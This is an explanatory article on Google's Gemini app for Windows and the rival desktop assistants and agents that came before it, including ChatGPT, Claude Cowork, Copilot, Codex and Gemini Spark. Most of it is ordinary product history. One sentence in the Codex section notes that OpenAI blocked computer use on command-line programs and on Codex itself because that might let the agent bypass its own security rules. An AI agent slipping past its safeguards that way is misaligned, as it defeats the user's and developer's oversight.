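# Google's Gemini desktop app for Windows

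## What a desktop assistant app is, and how Windows users reached Gemini before

The Gemini app for Windows is a free desktop program that lets people use Gemini, Google's AI assistant, without opening a web browser. Google released it worldwide on 10 September 2026 for Windows 10 and Windows 11. Pressing Alt and the space bar opens it over whatever program is in use. It can draw on the user's Gmail and Google Drive or pass longer tasks to an agent called Gemini Spark (Pettigrew, *The Gemini app is now available for Windows*, 2026).

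Google uses the name Gemini for both AI models and an app. The models produce the answers, and the app is the product people use to ask them questions, on the web, on a phone or in a desktop program. The models change much faster than the app. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Google added Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash to the app, according to the dates in its *Release Notes*.

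A desktop assistant connects a PC to such a model, which runs on the company's servers. A fairly small program on the PC sends the model the user's words and files and displays the response. These programs usually have an overlay, a small window that opens on top of the program in use, so someone writing a letter can ask a question and carry on writing.

The assistant is more useful if it can also get into the user's accounts, because otherwise it has little to go on beyond what the user types or uploads and what it can find on the web. Connected apps are the services, such as Gmail or Google Calendar, that a user allows Gemini to read or act in. In January 2026 Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which draws on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, but left the connections off until the user switched them on. In May it began adding other companies' services: OpenTable for booking restaurants,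 Canva for design and Instacart for groceries.

### From key press to answer

Suppose someone writing a budget report in Word wants to know what a colleague said about travel costs in an email last week. She presses Alt and the space bar.

That first step happens entirely on the PC. Windows lets a desktop program reserve a key combination through a function that Microsoft documents in *RegisterHotKey function (winuser.h)*. When the user presses a key, Windows looks for a matching reservation and sends a message to the program that made it. The program must already be running to receive that message, which is one reason assistants tend to sit in the system tray, the row of small icons beside the clock. A reservation typically fails if another program has already reserved the same combination, so two assistants cannot normally share Alt+Space.

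When the user types a question in the overlay, the app sends it to Google over the internet, along with any attached files. It does not send a report that is open underneath the overlay. For the model to work on that report, the user has to paste or upload it, or the app has to capture the screen. At launch, Google offered screen sharing only in the Mac app, according to Google's *Download Gemini for desktop*.

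Because the question is about email, Google's systems search her connected Gmail account and pass the relevant messages to the model with the question. Those messages are already on Google's servers, so they do not need to go through her PC. The model, which also runs on Google's side, writes an answer, and the program displays it. Her chat history syncs through her Google account, so she can continue the conversation on her phone.

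Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini's new Windows app lets you talk to Google's AI* that the Windows app does not run Gemini on the user's hardware. Google did not say in its launch post whether any processing happens locally, as PPC Land pointed out, but the Mac version suggests that Kerns is right. According to Google's *Use the Gemini app on Mac*, that version needs a stable internet connection and only about 200 MB of disk space. Even Gemini Nano, a small model that Chrome stores on some computers, takes up 4 GB. The Windows app should therefore give the same answers on an old PC as on a new one, but it can't answer without an internet connection.

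An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, files or other apps. Google released an early one, Gemini Agent, to Ultra subscribers in the United States in November 2025. It breaks a task into smaller steps and uses a tool for each, such as Gmail, Calendar, a research tool or a live web browser. It then uses the result of each step to guide the next. Google designed it to ask for confirmation before critical actions such as sending an email or buying something. The agent in the new Windows app is Gemini Spark, which Google announced in May 2026.

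### Browser tab, web app and native app

Nearly everything in that example would also work in a browser tab, so the case for a separate program depends on what Windows allows each to do.

A progressive web app, the halfway option between a browser tab and a native app, is a website that the browser installs as if it were a program. Microsoft's *Overview of Progressive Web Apps (PWAs)* explains that developers write it in HTML, CSS and JavaScript, and that it still runs in a browser engine even though it has its own icon and window. Developers build a native app for a single operating system, which costs more because Windows, macOS and Android each need their own code, whereas one web app can serve them all.

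In everyday use, an installed web app behaves much like any other program. It appears in the Start menu, the taskbar and the Alt+Tab switcher, and it can show notifications. According to Microsoft, Edge also has a setting called "Auto-start on device login" that opens the app when the user logs in. An ordinary browser tab has no such setting, so the user has to open the browser first.

The web app is weaker on keyboard shortcuts, because a key combination that works from inside any other program is essentially limited to native software. Microsoft documents its hot-key function for desktop apps only, and its list of Windows features available to installed web apps has no equivalent. The closest feature on that list is a menu of common tasks that appears when the user right-clicks the app's icon.

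A web app can read and save files on the PC, and list what is in a folder, once the user has granted access, according to Google's *The File System Access API* (2024). Early versions had to ask for access repeatedly, but Chrome has since added a way for users to grant lasting access, which Google's *Persistent permissions for the File System Access API* describes. A conventional Windows program doesn't need the browser's permission. It runs with the rights of the person who started it and can generally open any file that person can open.

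Web pages can capture the screen too, but only through a browser dialog in which the user confirms and picks a tab, a window or a whole monitor. The computer shows an indicator for as long as the sharing lasts, according to MDN's *Using the Screen Capture API*. The web standard, W3C's *Screen Capture*, requires browsers to offer that choice every time and doesn't allow the page to limit the options. A native Windows program can capture the screen without this dialog, so it can let users share a window with one gesture, as Gemini users on the Mac do by pressing both Command keys. But users then have to trust the developer with a decision they would have made themselves in the browser.

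The label "native" is used more loosely than these definitions suggest, because a Windows program can be a thin shell around a web page. Engadget's headline was *A native Gemini app is finally available for Windows PCs* (2026), while Li (2026), in *Google brings Gemini for desktop app to Windows*, found that the same app's window "is basically the website with a side panel". Both descriptions can be true, since a Windows program provides the shortcut and the tray icon, but the window's contents look like the web version. Pettigrew promised "more native desktop capabilities" over time, and so seems to concede that the first release had few of them.

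### Gemini on Windows before September 2026

The simplest route was the Gemini website, which works in Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Opera for anyone with a suitable Google Account who is at least 13 (or older, in some countries). According to Google, Chrome users could also type "@gemini" in the address bar, press Tab or the space bar, and enter a question, which opened the site with the question already submitted.

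People who wanted something more like a program could install the Gemini site as a progressive web app. In Edge the command is "Install this site as an app", a few levels down in the menu, and Chrome has a similar one. Pureinfotech's *How to install Google Gemini as an app on Windows 11, 10* still recommended this in January 2026, since Google had no native app for Windows. Installing the site put a Gemini icon on the taskbar and opened Gemini in a window without browser tabs. The chats, features and subscription were the same as in the browser. The icon saved a little time in finding Gemini, but users still had to leave the document they were working on and switch windows.

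Gemini in Chrome, an assistant inside the browser, was a bigger step because it could work from the pages the user had open. Google first limited it to subscribers on its Pro and Ultra plans, according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini is Now Available in Google Chrome for US Users*. On 18 September 2025, the company began opening it to all Windows and Mac desktop users in the United States who had set their language to English. Torres (2025), in *Go behind the browser with Chrome’s new AI features*, wrote that users could ask about the current page, compare information across several tabs, and use Calendar, YouTube and Maps without leaving the page. Torres also promised agent features within months.

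Those came on 28 January 2026, when Google added connected apps to Gemini in Chrome and moved it into a side panel that stays open as the user switches tabs. In an example from Google's *The new era of browsing*, Gemini finds an old email with the details of a conference, checks Google Flights and drafts a note telling colleagues when the traveller will arrive. The same update gave Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States a preview of auto browse, an agent that clicks buttons, fills in forms and moves between web pages itself. With the user's permission, it can sign in to sites using passwords saved in Google Password Manager. It pauses for the user's approval before making a purchase or posting on social media.

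The side panel can take in up to ten open tabs, according to Google's *Get started with Gemini in Chrome*. British desktop users began to get Gemini in Chrome only on 14 July 2026, two months before the Windows app came out. Dsilva announced the expansion in *We’re expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in the U.K* (2026).

Gemini in Chrome was arguably the better assistant for people who worked mostly in a browser, even after the Windows app arrived, because it could read the page they were asking about. It was much less useful to people working in Word, Photoshop or an accounting package, whereas a desktop app can at least open on top of those programs.

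### Free and paid plans

The Windows app and basic chat are free, but some of the app's features, including Gemini Spark and the video model Gemini Omni, require a subscription. In late November 2026, Google's *Get more out of Gemini* listed the following US prices, before a Black Friday discount. Google states the Ultra limits as five and twenty times those of Pro; the table shows them as multiples of the free allowance.

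| Plan | Price per month | Usage limit | Gemini 4 models listed | Storage | Auto browse in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 1× | None by name (automatic selection) | 15 GB | Not listed |
| Google AI Plus | $4.99 | 2× | Hydrogen | 400 GB | Yes |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | 4× | Hydrogen, Neon | 5 TB | Expanded |
| Google AI Ultra, lower tier | $99.99 | 20× | Hydrogen, Neon, Carbon | From 20 TB | Highest |
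| Google AI Ultra, upper tier | $199.99 | 80× | Hydrogen, Neon, Carbon | From 20 TB | Highest |

By then, Google had extended auto browse to its cheapest paid plan, though only in the United States and India. Google sells its paid plans to adults in more than 150 countries.

Until May 2026, Google limited Gemini use by counting prompts per day. It then switched to measuring the computing power each user consumes, which depends on the complexity of the prompt, the features it uses and the length of the chat. A person who asks short questions may never notice the limits, while one who generates videos could run out quickly. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly cap. When users reach the cap on the biggest models, Google moves them to smaller ones (Google, 2026). Subscribers can also buy extra credits.

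In May 2026 Google introduced the $100 Ultra tier and cut the upper one from $250 to $200. On 8 June it lowered Plus from $7.99 to $4.99 and doubled its storage; there is also a $9.99 version of Plus with 2 TB (Li, 2026, *Google AI Plus gets price drop to $4.99 and storage bump*). Pro now costs four times as much as the cheaper Plus plan for only twice the usage, so the reasons to pay for it are the Neon model, the storage, and extras such as YouTube Premium Lite in some countries.

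Companies buy Gemini separately. Google's office suite, Workspace, includes it from $14 per user per month, and Gemini Enterprise, which is for large organisations and firms that use Microsoft 365, starts at $30.

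## 2024 to summer 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft put assistants on the Windows desktop

By the time Google released its Windows app, ChatGPT and Claude had each been on Windows for almost two years. Their first apps did little more than put a chat window on the desktop. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Windows users agents that could work through folders of files and operate other programs.

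### The first apps, autumn 2024

OpenAI released an early version of its ChatGPT app for Windows on 17 October 2024, according to the company's *Windows App* release notes. It was available only to customers on the paid Plus, Team, Enterprise and Edu plans. Pressing Alt+Space opened a "companion window", a small chat window that stayed beside the user's other programs. Users could upload files and photos, and OpenAI suggested in its Microsoft Store listing that they use the app to summarise several documents at once.

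OpenAI added Advanced Voice Mode, a spoken conversation that the user can interrupt, to the app on 30 October 2024 and support for webcam photos on 7 November. On 14 November it added a screenshot button and made the app generally available, according to a post by OpenAI employee Alexander Embiricos reproduced in TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT introduces Work with Apps beta for macOS users* (2024).

The screenshot button used Windows' Snipping Tool, so the user chose a window, a region or the whole screen each time. OpenAI's notes for that day mention only still images, although Maginative's *OpenAI Adds Deeper System Integration to ChatGPT Desktop Apps* listed "screen sharing" among the Windows features, which could suggest a live view. In the same round of updates, Mac users got a beta feature that let ChatGPT work with programming tools such as VS Code and Xcode.

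Anthropic announced its Claude app for Windows and Mac on 31 October 2024, in a post carried by TestingCatalog's *Desktop version of Claude app arrives for Windows and macOS* (2024). Free users could try the public beta from the first day. McKay, in *Claude Desktop App Now Available for Mac and Windows*, found no major differences from the website apart from the convenience of a separate program with a keyboard shortcut. On Windows the shortcut was Ctrl+Alt+Space, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic unveils Claude AI desktop app with Windows on Arm support*, so it did not conflict with apps that used Alt+Space.

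Earlier that October, Anthropic had introduced a more powerful feature called computer use, in which the model looks at screenshots, moves the cursor, clicks and types. Anthropic offered it only to developers, who had to build it into their own software. Claude's Windows app did not get computer use until April 2026, about seventeen months after the app's release.

### Copilot, from installed website to file search

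Copilot comes with Windows, so Microsoft didn't have to persuade anyone to download it. Until late 2024, however, it was a progressive web app, much like the one Gemini users could make in Edge. On 10 December 2024 Microsoft began replacing it with a native version for Windows Insiders, who test Windows features before general release. Microsoft's *Update for Copilot for Windows begins rolling out to Windows Insiders* (2024) announced a "quick view" for Windows 10 and 11, a window that users could open with Alt+Space, move and resize.

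Three months later, Microsoft again announced a native app, in *Update for Copilot on Windows begins rolling out to Windows Insiders* (2025). This one used XAML, Microsoft's language for laying out Windows interfaces, which suggests that the December version's interface had still relied on web technology. The update also added a panel of past chats and let users ask about the PC itself, such as how to set up a Bluetooth headset, and get instructions for the installed version of Windows.

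In April 2025 Copilot gained access to local files and to the screen. With file search, users could ask it to find a CV or check a budget file for last month's restaurant spending. It could read Word, Excel, PowerPoint, PDF and plain-text files, subject to the user's permission settings. Copilot Vision let users share a browser or app window by clicking a glasses icon, and then gave spoken guidance about its contents. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows Vision and file search begin rolling out* (2025) describes both features.

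An update in August 2025 added a home page listing recently used files, which the user could attach to a chat with a click. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows semantic search and new homepage begin rolling out* (2025) told testers that Copilot did not scan the whole system and that a file stayed private until they sent it. These dates are for Insiders, so most Windows users will have received the features later. In each case Copilot found things and gave advice, but the user still had to carry out the task.

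### Claude Cowork and work in folders

Anthropic's first agent for local files was Claude Code, a tool for programmers that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands. Anthropic noticed that developers were using it for all kinds of other jobs, and built Cowork as a version for people who don't program.

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026, only for the Mac and only for subscribers to Max, its most expensive individual plan at the time. Cowork reached Windows on 10 February, on all paid plans and with the same features as on the Mac, according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026). Anthropic still called it a research preview. The company made Cowork generally available on both systems on 9 April, according to its release notes.

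In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wants to turn a pile of expense screenshots into a spreadsheet. She opens Cowork in the Claude desktop app and chooses the folder that holds the screenshots. Claude can then read, edit and create files in that folder, but not in folders she hasn't connected. The app enforces this limit, not Windows, so she depends on the app to keep Claude out of her other folders.

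She then describes the spreadsheet she wants. Claude makes a plan and works through it, telling her what it is doing. She can correct it before it finishes, or queue another task.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that the work happens in two places on her PC. The part that handles the conversation and reads and writes files runs directly on Windows. Code that Claude writes, such as a short script to add up the amounts, runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own Linux operating system. Hyper-V, Microsoft's virtualisation software, keeps the virtual machine separate from Windows.

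A faulty script should therefore not be able to damage the rest of the PC. The screenshots are less well protected, because Claude can change files in the connected folder without going through the virtual machine. Claude asks for approval before it takes a significant action, but it can delete files if the user tells it to. Anthropic warned that it might misread an instruction, so "tidy up this folder" is a riskier request than "make a new spreadsheet and leave the originals alone".

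At the end, the finished spreadsheet is in the folder, and she can open it in Excel like any other file.

When a task needs something that isn't in a folder, Claude first tries its connectors, which are direct links to services such as Slack or Google Calendar. If there isn't a connector for the service, it can use computer use to operate the browser or another program through the screen. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) introduced this for Pro and Max subscribers on 23 March. Windows users got it on 3 April, according to an update to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026).

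Claude asks permission before using each new program, and the user can stop it at any point. But computer use does not run in a virtual machine, and Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that nothing isolates Claude from the applications it operates. Clicking through a screen is also slower and more error-prone than using a connector.

Cowork initially worked only while the user's PC was on. On 7 July Anthropic began moving sessions to its own servers, starting with Max subscribers, so that work could continue after the user closed their laptop. The cloud version also let people use Cowork from a phone or browser.

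### Codex and ChatGPT Work

OpenAI also released its coding agent, Codex, as a Mac app in early 2026 and as a Windows app on 4 March, according to the company's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026). Developers could assign several agents to different parts of a project, then review their changes. The Decoder reported that more than 500,000 developers had joined the waiting list for the Windows version. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases Codex App for Windows* noted that it was available on every ChatGPT plan, including the free one.

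OpenAI's Codex runs its agent on Windows in what The Decoder described as a sandbox at the level of the operating system, rather than in a virtual machine. The agent's commands run under special Windows user accounts with restricted rights, so Windows can block access to files outside the agent's permitted area. This setup lets the agent use ordinary Windows tools such as PowerShell, which is useful to people writing Windows software. Claude's scripts, by contrast, run in Linux even on a Windows PC.

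Codex gained computer use on Windows 11 on 29 May, about a month after the Mac, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows*. On Windows, Codex moved the real pointer and typed in the foreground, so the user couldn't keep working in the same Windows session (The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* (2026)). Claude seems to have had the same limitation, since Anthropic's guide still listed work in background windows only for recent versions of macOS in November 2026.

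OpenAI did not make Codex's computer use available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland until June (OpenAI's changelog, *Now in Europe*). Like Claude, Codex prompts users to approve each program, but they can choose "Always allow" to stop repeat prompts. In the Mac version, which OpenAI documented first, Codex could not use the feature to operate command-line programs or itself, because that might let it bypass its own security rules (OpenAI's *Computer Use*).

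By July more than five million people were using Codex every week, and OpenAI said over a million of them used it for work other than software development. On 9 July it turned the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app for Windows and Mac with three modes: Chat for ordinary questions, Codex for programming, and Work, a new agent for longer office tasks such as building a spreadsheet or slide deck. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) announced that all three were available in the desktop app on every plan, including Free.

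Work is OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Cowork. The user opens a local folder in the desktop app, describes the result, and approves important actions as the agent proceeds. Work can also draw on services such as Slack and Google Drive, use a built-in browser, run on a schedule and operate other programs. It has direct access to local files only on the desktop, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. On the web and on phones, it runs on OpenAI's servers.

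The launch left users with a confusing set of products. According to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, those who already had the 2024 app could keep it as ChatGPT Classic, which would still get security fixes but might not get new agent features. OpenAI also explained that Work tasks begun on the web would not at first appear in Work on the desktop. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted that explanation and said it failed to clarify matters.

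Some OpenAI features remained only on the Mac. One is Appshots, which attaches the front window to a chat when the user presses both Command keys, the same shortcut that Google's Mac app uses. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes Appshots for Mac windows only. Like Google, OpenAI gave Mac users the better desktop tools first.

### The position on 9 September 2026

Google released its app the next day, almost 23 months after ChatGPT's early version and a little over 22 months after Claude's. The gap was much shorter for agents, as Cowork had been on Windows for seven months, Codex for six and ChatGPT Work for two.

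Google was further behind on features than those last figures suggest. It still offered screen sharing only in its Mac app, while ChatGPT users on Windows had been able to attach screenshots since November 2024. By September 2026, both rivals could also change files on the PC and operate other Windows programs, well beyond answering questions in an overlay.

OpenAI and Anthropic differed most on price. Anthropic offers chat on every plan but limits Cowork to paid plans, which start with Pro at $20 a month, according to Fast.io's *How to Download and Set Up Claude Cowork*. OpenAI included its agents in the free plan, though longer tasks use up more of the allowance. The Copilot row in the table describes the version Insiders had in August 2025, which is more than a year older than the versions in the other rows, so it may well understate what Microsoft's app can do.

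| App on Windows | Price | Local files | Screen access | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Free; paid plans available | Work and Codex use folders the user opens | Screenshots in ChatGPT Classic; computer use in the new app | Work for office tasks, Codex for programming |
| Claude | Chat free; Cowork from $20 a month | Cowork reads, edits and creates files in chosen folders | Computer use on Pro and Max | Cowork for office tasks, Claude Code for programming |
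| Copilot (August 2025) | Comes with Windows | Finds files and answers questions about them | Vision views a window the user shares | None in the April or August 2025 updates |

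## September 2025 to July 2026: Google's search app for Windows and the Gemini app for Mac

Google released a search app for Windows and a Gemini app for the Mac before it released the Gemini app for Windows. The two earlier apps came out worldwide a day apart in April 2026, and some news sites wrote about the search app as if it were the Windows version of the Mac app.

### The Google app for Windows

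Google began testing the search app on 16 September 2025, according to 9to5Google's *New ‘Google app for Windows’ brings Spotlight-esque local, Drive, web, and Lens* (2025). It started in Labs, Google's programme for volunteers to try unfinished products, so people had to opt in before downloading it. Only users in the United States could take part (Müller, *Google app now available globally*, 2026).

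Pressing Alt+Space opens a pill-shaped search box over the program in use. The app searches the web, the files on the PC, the installed programs and the user's Google Drive, and groups the results under the box. Someone who types "budget" might see a spreadsheet on the PC, another in Drive and some web pages. The app can also launch programs and immediately answer simple factual questions, as Google's website does. Mac users have long had something similar in Spotlight, Apple's built-in search.

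Users sign in with a Google account the first time they run the app. They can then let it access Drive and the files on the PC, according to Neowin's *Google's new Windows app unifies search across your PC and the web*.

The app also includes Lens, Google's tool for searching with images. The user selects part of the screen, such as a menu in a foreign language or a maths problem, and Google translates it or looks it up. For longer questions, the app has AI Mode, the part of Google Search that writes an answer with links and takes follow-up questions. Android Authority noted during the test that people who didn't want AI could keep to the ordinary search results.

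On 14 April 2026 Google released the app worldwide, in English, for Windows 10 and later. *The Google app for desktop is now available for Windows users* (Mahagaokar, 2026) described this version as "upgraded". The main addition seems to have been screen sharing, since Google had not mentioned it when it announced the test. The user shares one window or the whole screen and asks questions about it, which suits a long document better than selecting one piece at a time with Lens.

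Windows users could therefore share their screen with a Google program from April 2026. They just couldn't do it in a Gemini app.

Anyone aged 13 or over can use the search app, but Google says AI Mode does not yet support every account, country and language. The menus are in English, though Müller found that users could ask questions in other languages.

### What reviewers thought of the search

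In September 2025, Android Authority thought Google's app already looked like a better and faster replacement for Windows' own search, which has a reputation for being slow and inconsistent.

PCWorld's *Hands on* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion after a trial of the April version. When searching for the word "Google", Windows' own search found far more of the PC's contents than Google's app did. The app couldn't find files in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, and didn't seem able to search Google Photos either. The lack of OneDrive search matters because many Windows users keep their documents there, sometimes without having thought about it.

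The reviewer credited the app with finding files stored on the PC but also listed "local documents" among the things it couldn't see. A possible explanation for the discrepancy is that Windows often keeps the Documents folder in OneDrive. The search result was poor for a company that built its business on search, but one search on one PC is thin evidence, and the reviewer acknowledged that other people's results would differ.

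Screen sharing did better when the reviewer asked for help with a game of Microsoft Solitaire. Google's app misread some cards and listed others that weren't there, but it was much better at identifying cards and suggesting moves than Microsoft's Copilot had been. PCWorld later added a correction because the reviewer had opened a less powerful version of Copilot that did not include Copilot Vision. The test is therefore little evidence of whether Google's screen sharing was better than Microsoft's, though it does show that Google's was useful, if unreliable.

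PCWorld also complained that the app kept leading users back to AI. Even in the "All" view, which is supposed to resemble an ordinary results page, an AI summary came first. The reviewer concluded that the app was mainly a "front door to Gemini" and that Google already had enough of those.

### How it became a "Gemini app for Windows"

That description is a fair criticism, but it also helps explain how people confused the two products. Engadget's *Google's new Windows app is yet another way to access Gemini* took a similar line in its headline. Tech Edition's *Google launches Gemini app for Windows desktops worldwide* went further, calling the program the "Gemini Windows app" throughout. It also gave the release date as 18 April, four days after the actual date.

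The search app is separate from the Gemini app, but the two are easy to confuse because AI Mode's answers come from a Gemini model. Mahagaokar works on Google Search, and the announcement of the worldwide release does not use the word Gemini.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the Mac app on X as "the first time we're bringing the @Geminiapp to desktop". *Google introduces the Gemini app on Mac* (The Tech Outlook, 2026) reproduces his post. The program Google had released for Windows a day earlier was therefore not a Gemini app.

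An article from before 10 September 2026 that reports a new Gemini app from Google for Windows is almost certainly about the search app. The search app could search the PC's own files and share the screen, but this was not evidence that the later Gemini app would do either.

### The Gemini app for Mac

Google released the Gemini app for Mac on 15 April 2026, free and in every country where it offers Gemini. The app needs macOS 15 (Sequoia) or later. Google's current requirements also specify an Apple Silicon processor, which rules out older Macs with Intel chips.

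Option+Space opens a small "Ask Gemini" bar, and Option+Shift+Space opens the full window. *Google launches native Gemini app for Mac* (Li, 2026) describes the full window as identical to the Gemini website, with the same side panel. A plus button on the small bar lets the user attach files from the Mac, Google Drive or Google Photos, or material from NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with a collection of sources. Other menus offer image, video and music generation, a choice of models, and Deep Research, which prepares longer reports.

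The same plus button has a "Share window" command, which a website can't match as smoothly. In an example from Google's *Now available* (2026), a user looking at a complicated chart shares the window and asks for the three biggest takeaways, without having to save or describe the chart. The app can also read a whole web page, including parts scrolled out of view, according to Engadget's *Google unleashes a native Gemini app for the Mac*.

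Companies and schools got the Mac app on the same day as everyone else. Google turned it on by default for organisations that already used Gemini, and their administrators controlled it with the same settings as Gemini on the web. An organisation that let staff use the website therefore also allowed the Mac app, including window sharing, unless its administrator changed the settings.

Early reviewers liked having the app but wanted it to do more. MacStories' *Google Releases Gemini for Mac* described it as "a cut above" the web app its writer had made with Safari, and noted that all the old chats appeared immediately. Android Authority's *I tried the new Gemini Mac app* (2026) expressed more disappointment. Its reviewer had wanted a replacement for Spotlight, but the Mac app couldn't search local files. Unlike Spotlight, its small bar didn't even show the answer to a simple multiplication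 in place.

The reviewer also wished the Mac app had Gemini Live, the spoken conversation mode on phones, and a way to switch between work and personal accounts. These gaps were more annoying because Google had already built a Spotlight-like search app for Windows. Mac users had to find a file themselves before attaching it to a Gemini chat. The Windows app could search for the file, but Windows had no Gemini app to attach it in.

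One commenter at MacRumors (2026) said they deleted the app after half an hour because it kept adding itself back to the programs that open at login after they had removed it in the system settings. Opening at login keeps the keyboard shortcut ready, but that doesn't excuse overriding the user's choice, if this single complaint is accurate.

### How quickly Google built it

Josh Woodward, who leads the Gemini app and Google Labs, wrote on X that Google had "recruited a small team" in response to feedback. He said the team had built more than 100 features in less than 100 days, entirely in Swift, Apple's programming language. The newsletter 94040 quoted the post in *Gemini For Mac Doesn't Seem Like A Big Deal* and inferred that if the 100 days ran up to the release, work began no earlier than January 2026, when ChatGPT and Claude had both been on the desktop for more than a year.

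Pichai said the team had gone from an idea to a working prototype in "a few days" using Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. The two accounts are broadly consistent if the team then spent up to three months preparing the prototype for release.

The speed is impressive, but "100+ features" is hard to assess because Woodward's post didn't list them or explain what counted as one. Google already had the models, the chat history and tools such as image generation on its servers, and the main window copied the website. The new work was presumably in the Mac-specific parts, such as the shortcut, the small bar and window sharing. Both men also stood to benefit from the story, Pichai especially, because it advertised Antigravity.

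According to iDrop News' *Google's Gemini App Hits the Mac*, the first release was also less ambitious than Bloomberg's Mark Gurman had led people to expect when he revealed the project less than a month earlier. Google promised more in the coming months, and on 30 June it added Gemini Spark for Ultra subscribers.

### Dictation and editing by voice

The next big addition came on 29 July 2026, when *Gemini for macOS adds new natural language capabilities* (Friedman and Zhou, 2026) introduced a way to speak into any window on the Mac by holding down the Fn key. Google calls it "Speak to Window" in the settings.

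In its basic form, this is dictation. Someone writing an email puts the cursor in the message, holds Fn and talks. Gemini removes the "ums" and "ahs" and inserts tidy text at the cursor. It also handles corrections made mid-sentence, so "let's meet Tuesday, no, Wednesday" should come out as a plan to meet on Wednesday. For a longer passage, the user can double-tap Fn, speak hands-free, and tap again to finish.

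A second mode, which Google calls reasoning, is off by default. When it is on, Gemini uses what is on the screen and can follow instructions as well as transcribe words. In one of Google's examples, the user highlights files from the vet and asks for an email to the kennel summarising the dog's medical history. In another, the user highlights rough notes and asks for an executive summary, which Gemini inserts where it is needed. Gemini can also edit pictures, such as by making a dark-mode version of an illustration.

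With reasoning on, Gemini has to distinguish instructions from dictation. "Turn these notes into a summary" could be an instruction or a sentence the user wants in an email to a colleague. Google's *Gemini for macOS* says Gemini can tell the difference. People who only want dictation can avoid the problem by leaving reasoning off.

Gemini may replace highlighted text with its answer, which is right for a rewrite but not for a user who only wanted to ask about the passage. Google advises users to highlight the text, hold Fn, start speaking and then deselect the text. Anyone who forgets to deselect it could overwrite their own notes.

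Google offered the voice feature to all users of the Mac app, without a subscription, though only in English at first. It improved on the April version, in which Gemini could look at another program through window sharing but the user had to copy the answer across. Gemini could now put its answer directly into the document.

### Five months without a Gemini app for Windows

Google did not explain the wait in its April announcements of the two programs or in Pettigrew's post when the Windows app arrived. Any explanation is a guess, but the dates and the products offer some clues.

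Google has rarely made desktop programs for consumers. Li (2026), in *‘Google app for desktop’ launches on Windows*, listed only a handful, including Chrome and Drive, and noted that the company prefers web apps. This helps explain why Google was late on both systems, though it doesn't explain why the Mac came first.

Different teams seem to have made the two apps. The search app came from Google Search, while Li reported on 14 April that the Gemini team was working on a Mac app. So Google probably never made a single decision to release a search app for Windows and a Gemini app for the Mac. The Gemini team started with the Mac, as OpenAI and Anthropic had with their agents, and wrote the app in Swift, so the team couldn't simply reuse the interface on Windows.

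Technical difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the length of the gap. At the pace Woodward described, a team that started on a Windows version on 15 April would have finished by late July. Google took 148 days, and the app it released was mostly the website in a window. Meanwhile, it added an agent and voice editing to the Mac app, which suggests that Windows was a lower priority.

The search app may have made a Gemini app for Windows seem less urgent, because it already offered AI answers and screen sharing from a keyboard shortcut. Google appears to have done little to coordinate the two apps. It gave both the same shortcut, Alt+Space, so people who want to run both will normally have to change one.

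## May to early September 2026: the Gemini Spark agent

Gemini Spark is the agent that Google later made available in the Windows app. Google announced it on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference. For the first six weeks Spark worked only on Google's servers, and people used it through the Gemini website or the phone app. On 30 June it gained access to files on the Mac.

Spark's predecessor from November 2025, Gemini Agent, already browsed the web from Google's servers and kept the user's sign-in cookies between sessions, according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*. Google promoted Spark as more proactive because users could give it a standing job to do unattended. In one example from Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), Spark flags new or hidden subscription fees in each month's credit card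 statement. In another, it monitors the inbox for messages from a child's school and sends both parents a daily list of deadlines.

### The model and the computers it uses

Spark first ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model Google released on the same day, according to Google's *Gemini 3.5*. A model can only produce output such as text, so an agent also needs software called a harness. The harness runs the tools the model requests, gives it the results and repeats the process until the task is finished.

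Spark's harness is Antigravity, which Google also sells as a coding tool. Willison (2026) found this confusing because Antigravity was already the name of a desktop app, a command-line tool, a developer kit and a code editor. A harness made for programming suits an agent that sometimes has to write a short script, for example to add up a column of figures.

Spark uses two Google-hosted machines: a remote browser, separate from the user's Chrome, for visiting websites, and a remote computer for running code. Between sessions, the browser keeps sign-in cookies and the computer keeps files. Users can delete either set of data in the settings, and turning Spark off deletes both, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*.

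Google gave its business customers a different description. In a passage that Willison quoted, Google Cloud promised that every task would run in a new, isolated, temporary virtual machine. Google may load the saved files into a new machine for each task, or the business version may work differently.

On 30 July Spark became able to work in a third place, the user's own copy of Chrome, through the auto browse feature that Google had previewed in January. *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026) gave the example of arranging to view flats. Google offered the integration in the United States first. Chrome shows a permission prompt the first time, and Spark shows another before each browsing task. Because the integration works in desktop Chrome, American subscribers could have Spark operate a browser on a Windows PC about six weeks before the Gemini app for Windows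 came out.

### Tasks, schedules and skills

A task is a goal that the user describes in ordinary language, such as planning a business trip to London. Each task has its own thread, like a chat. A panel beside the thread lists the steps Spark has finished, its current step and the steps it still plans to take. It also shows which files Spark has read or changed.

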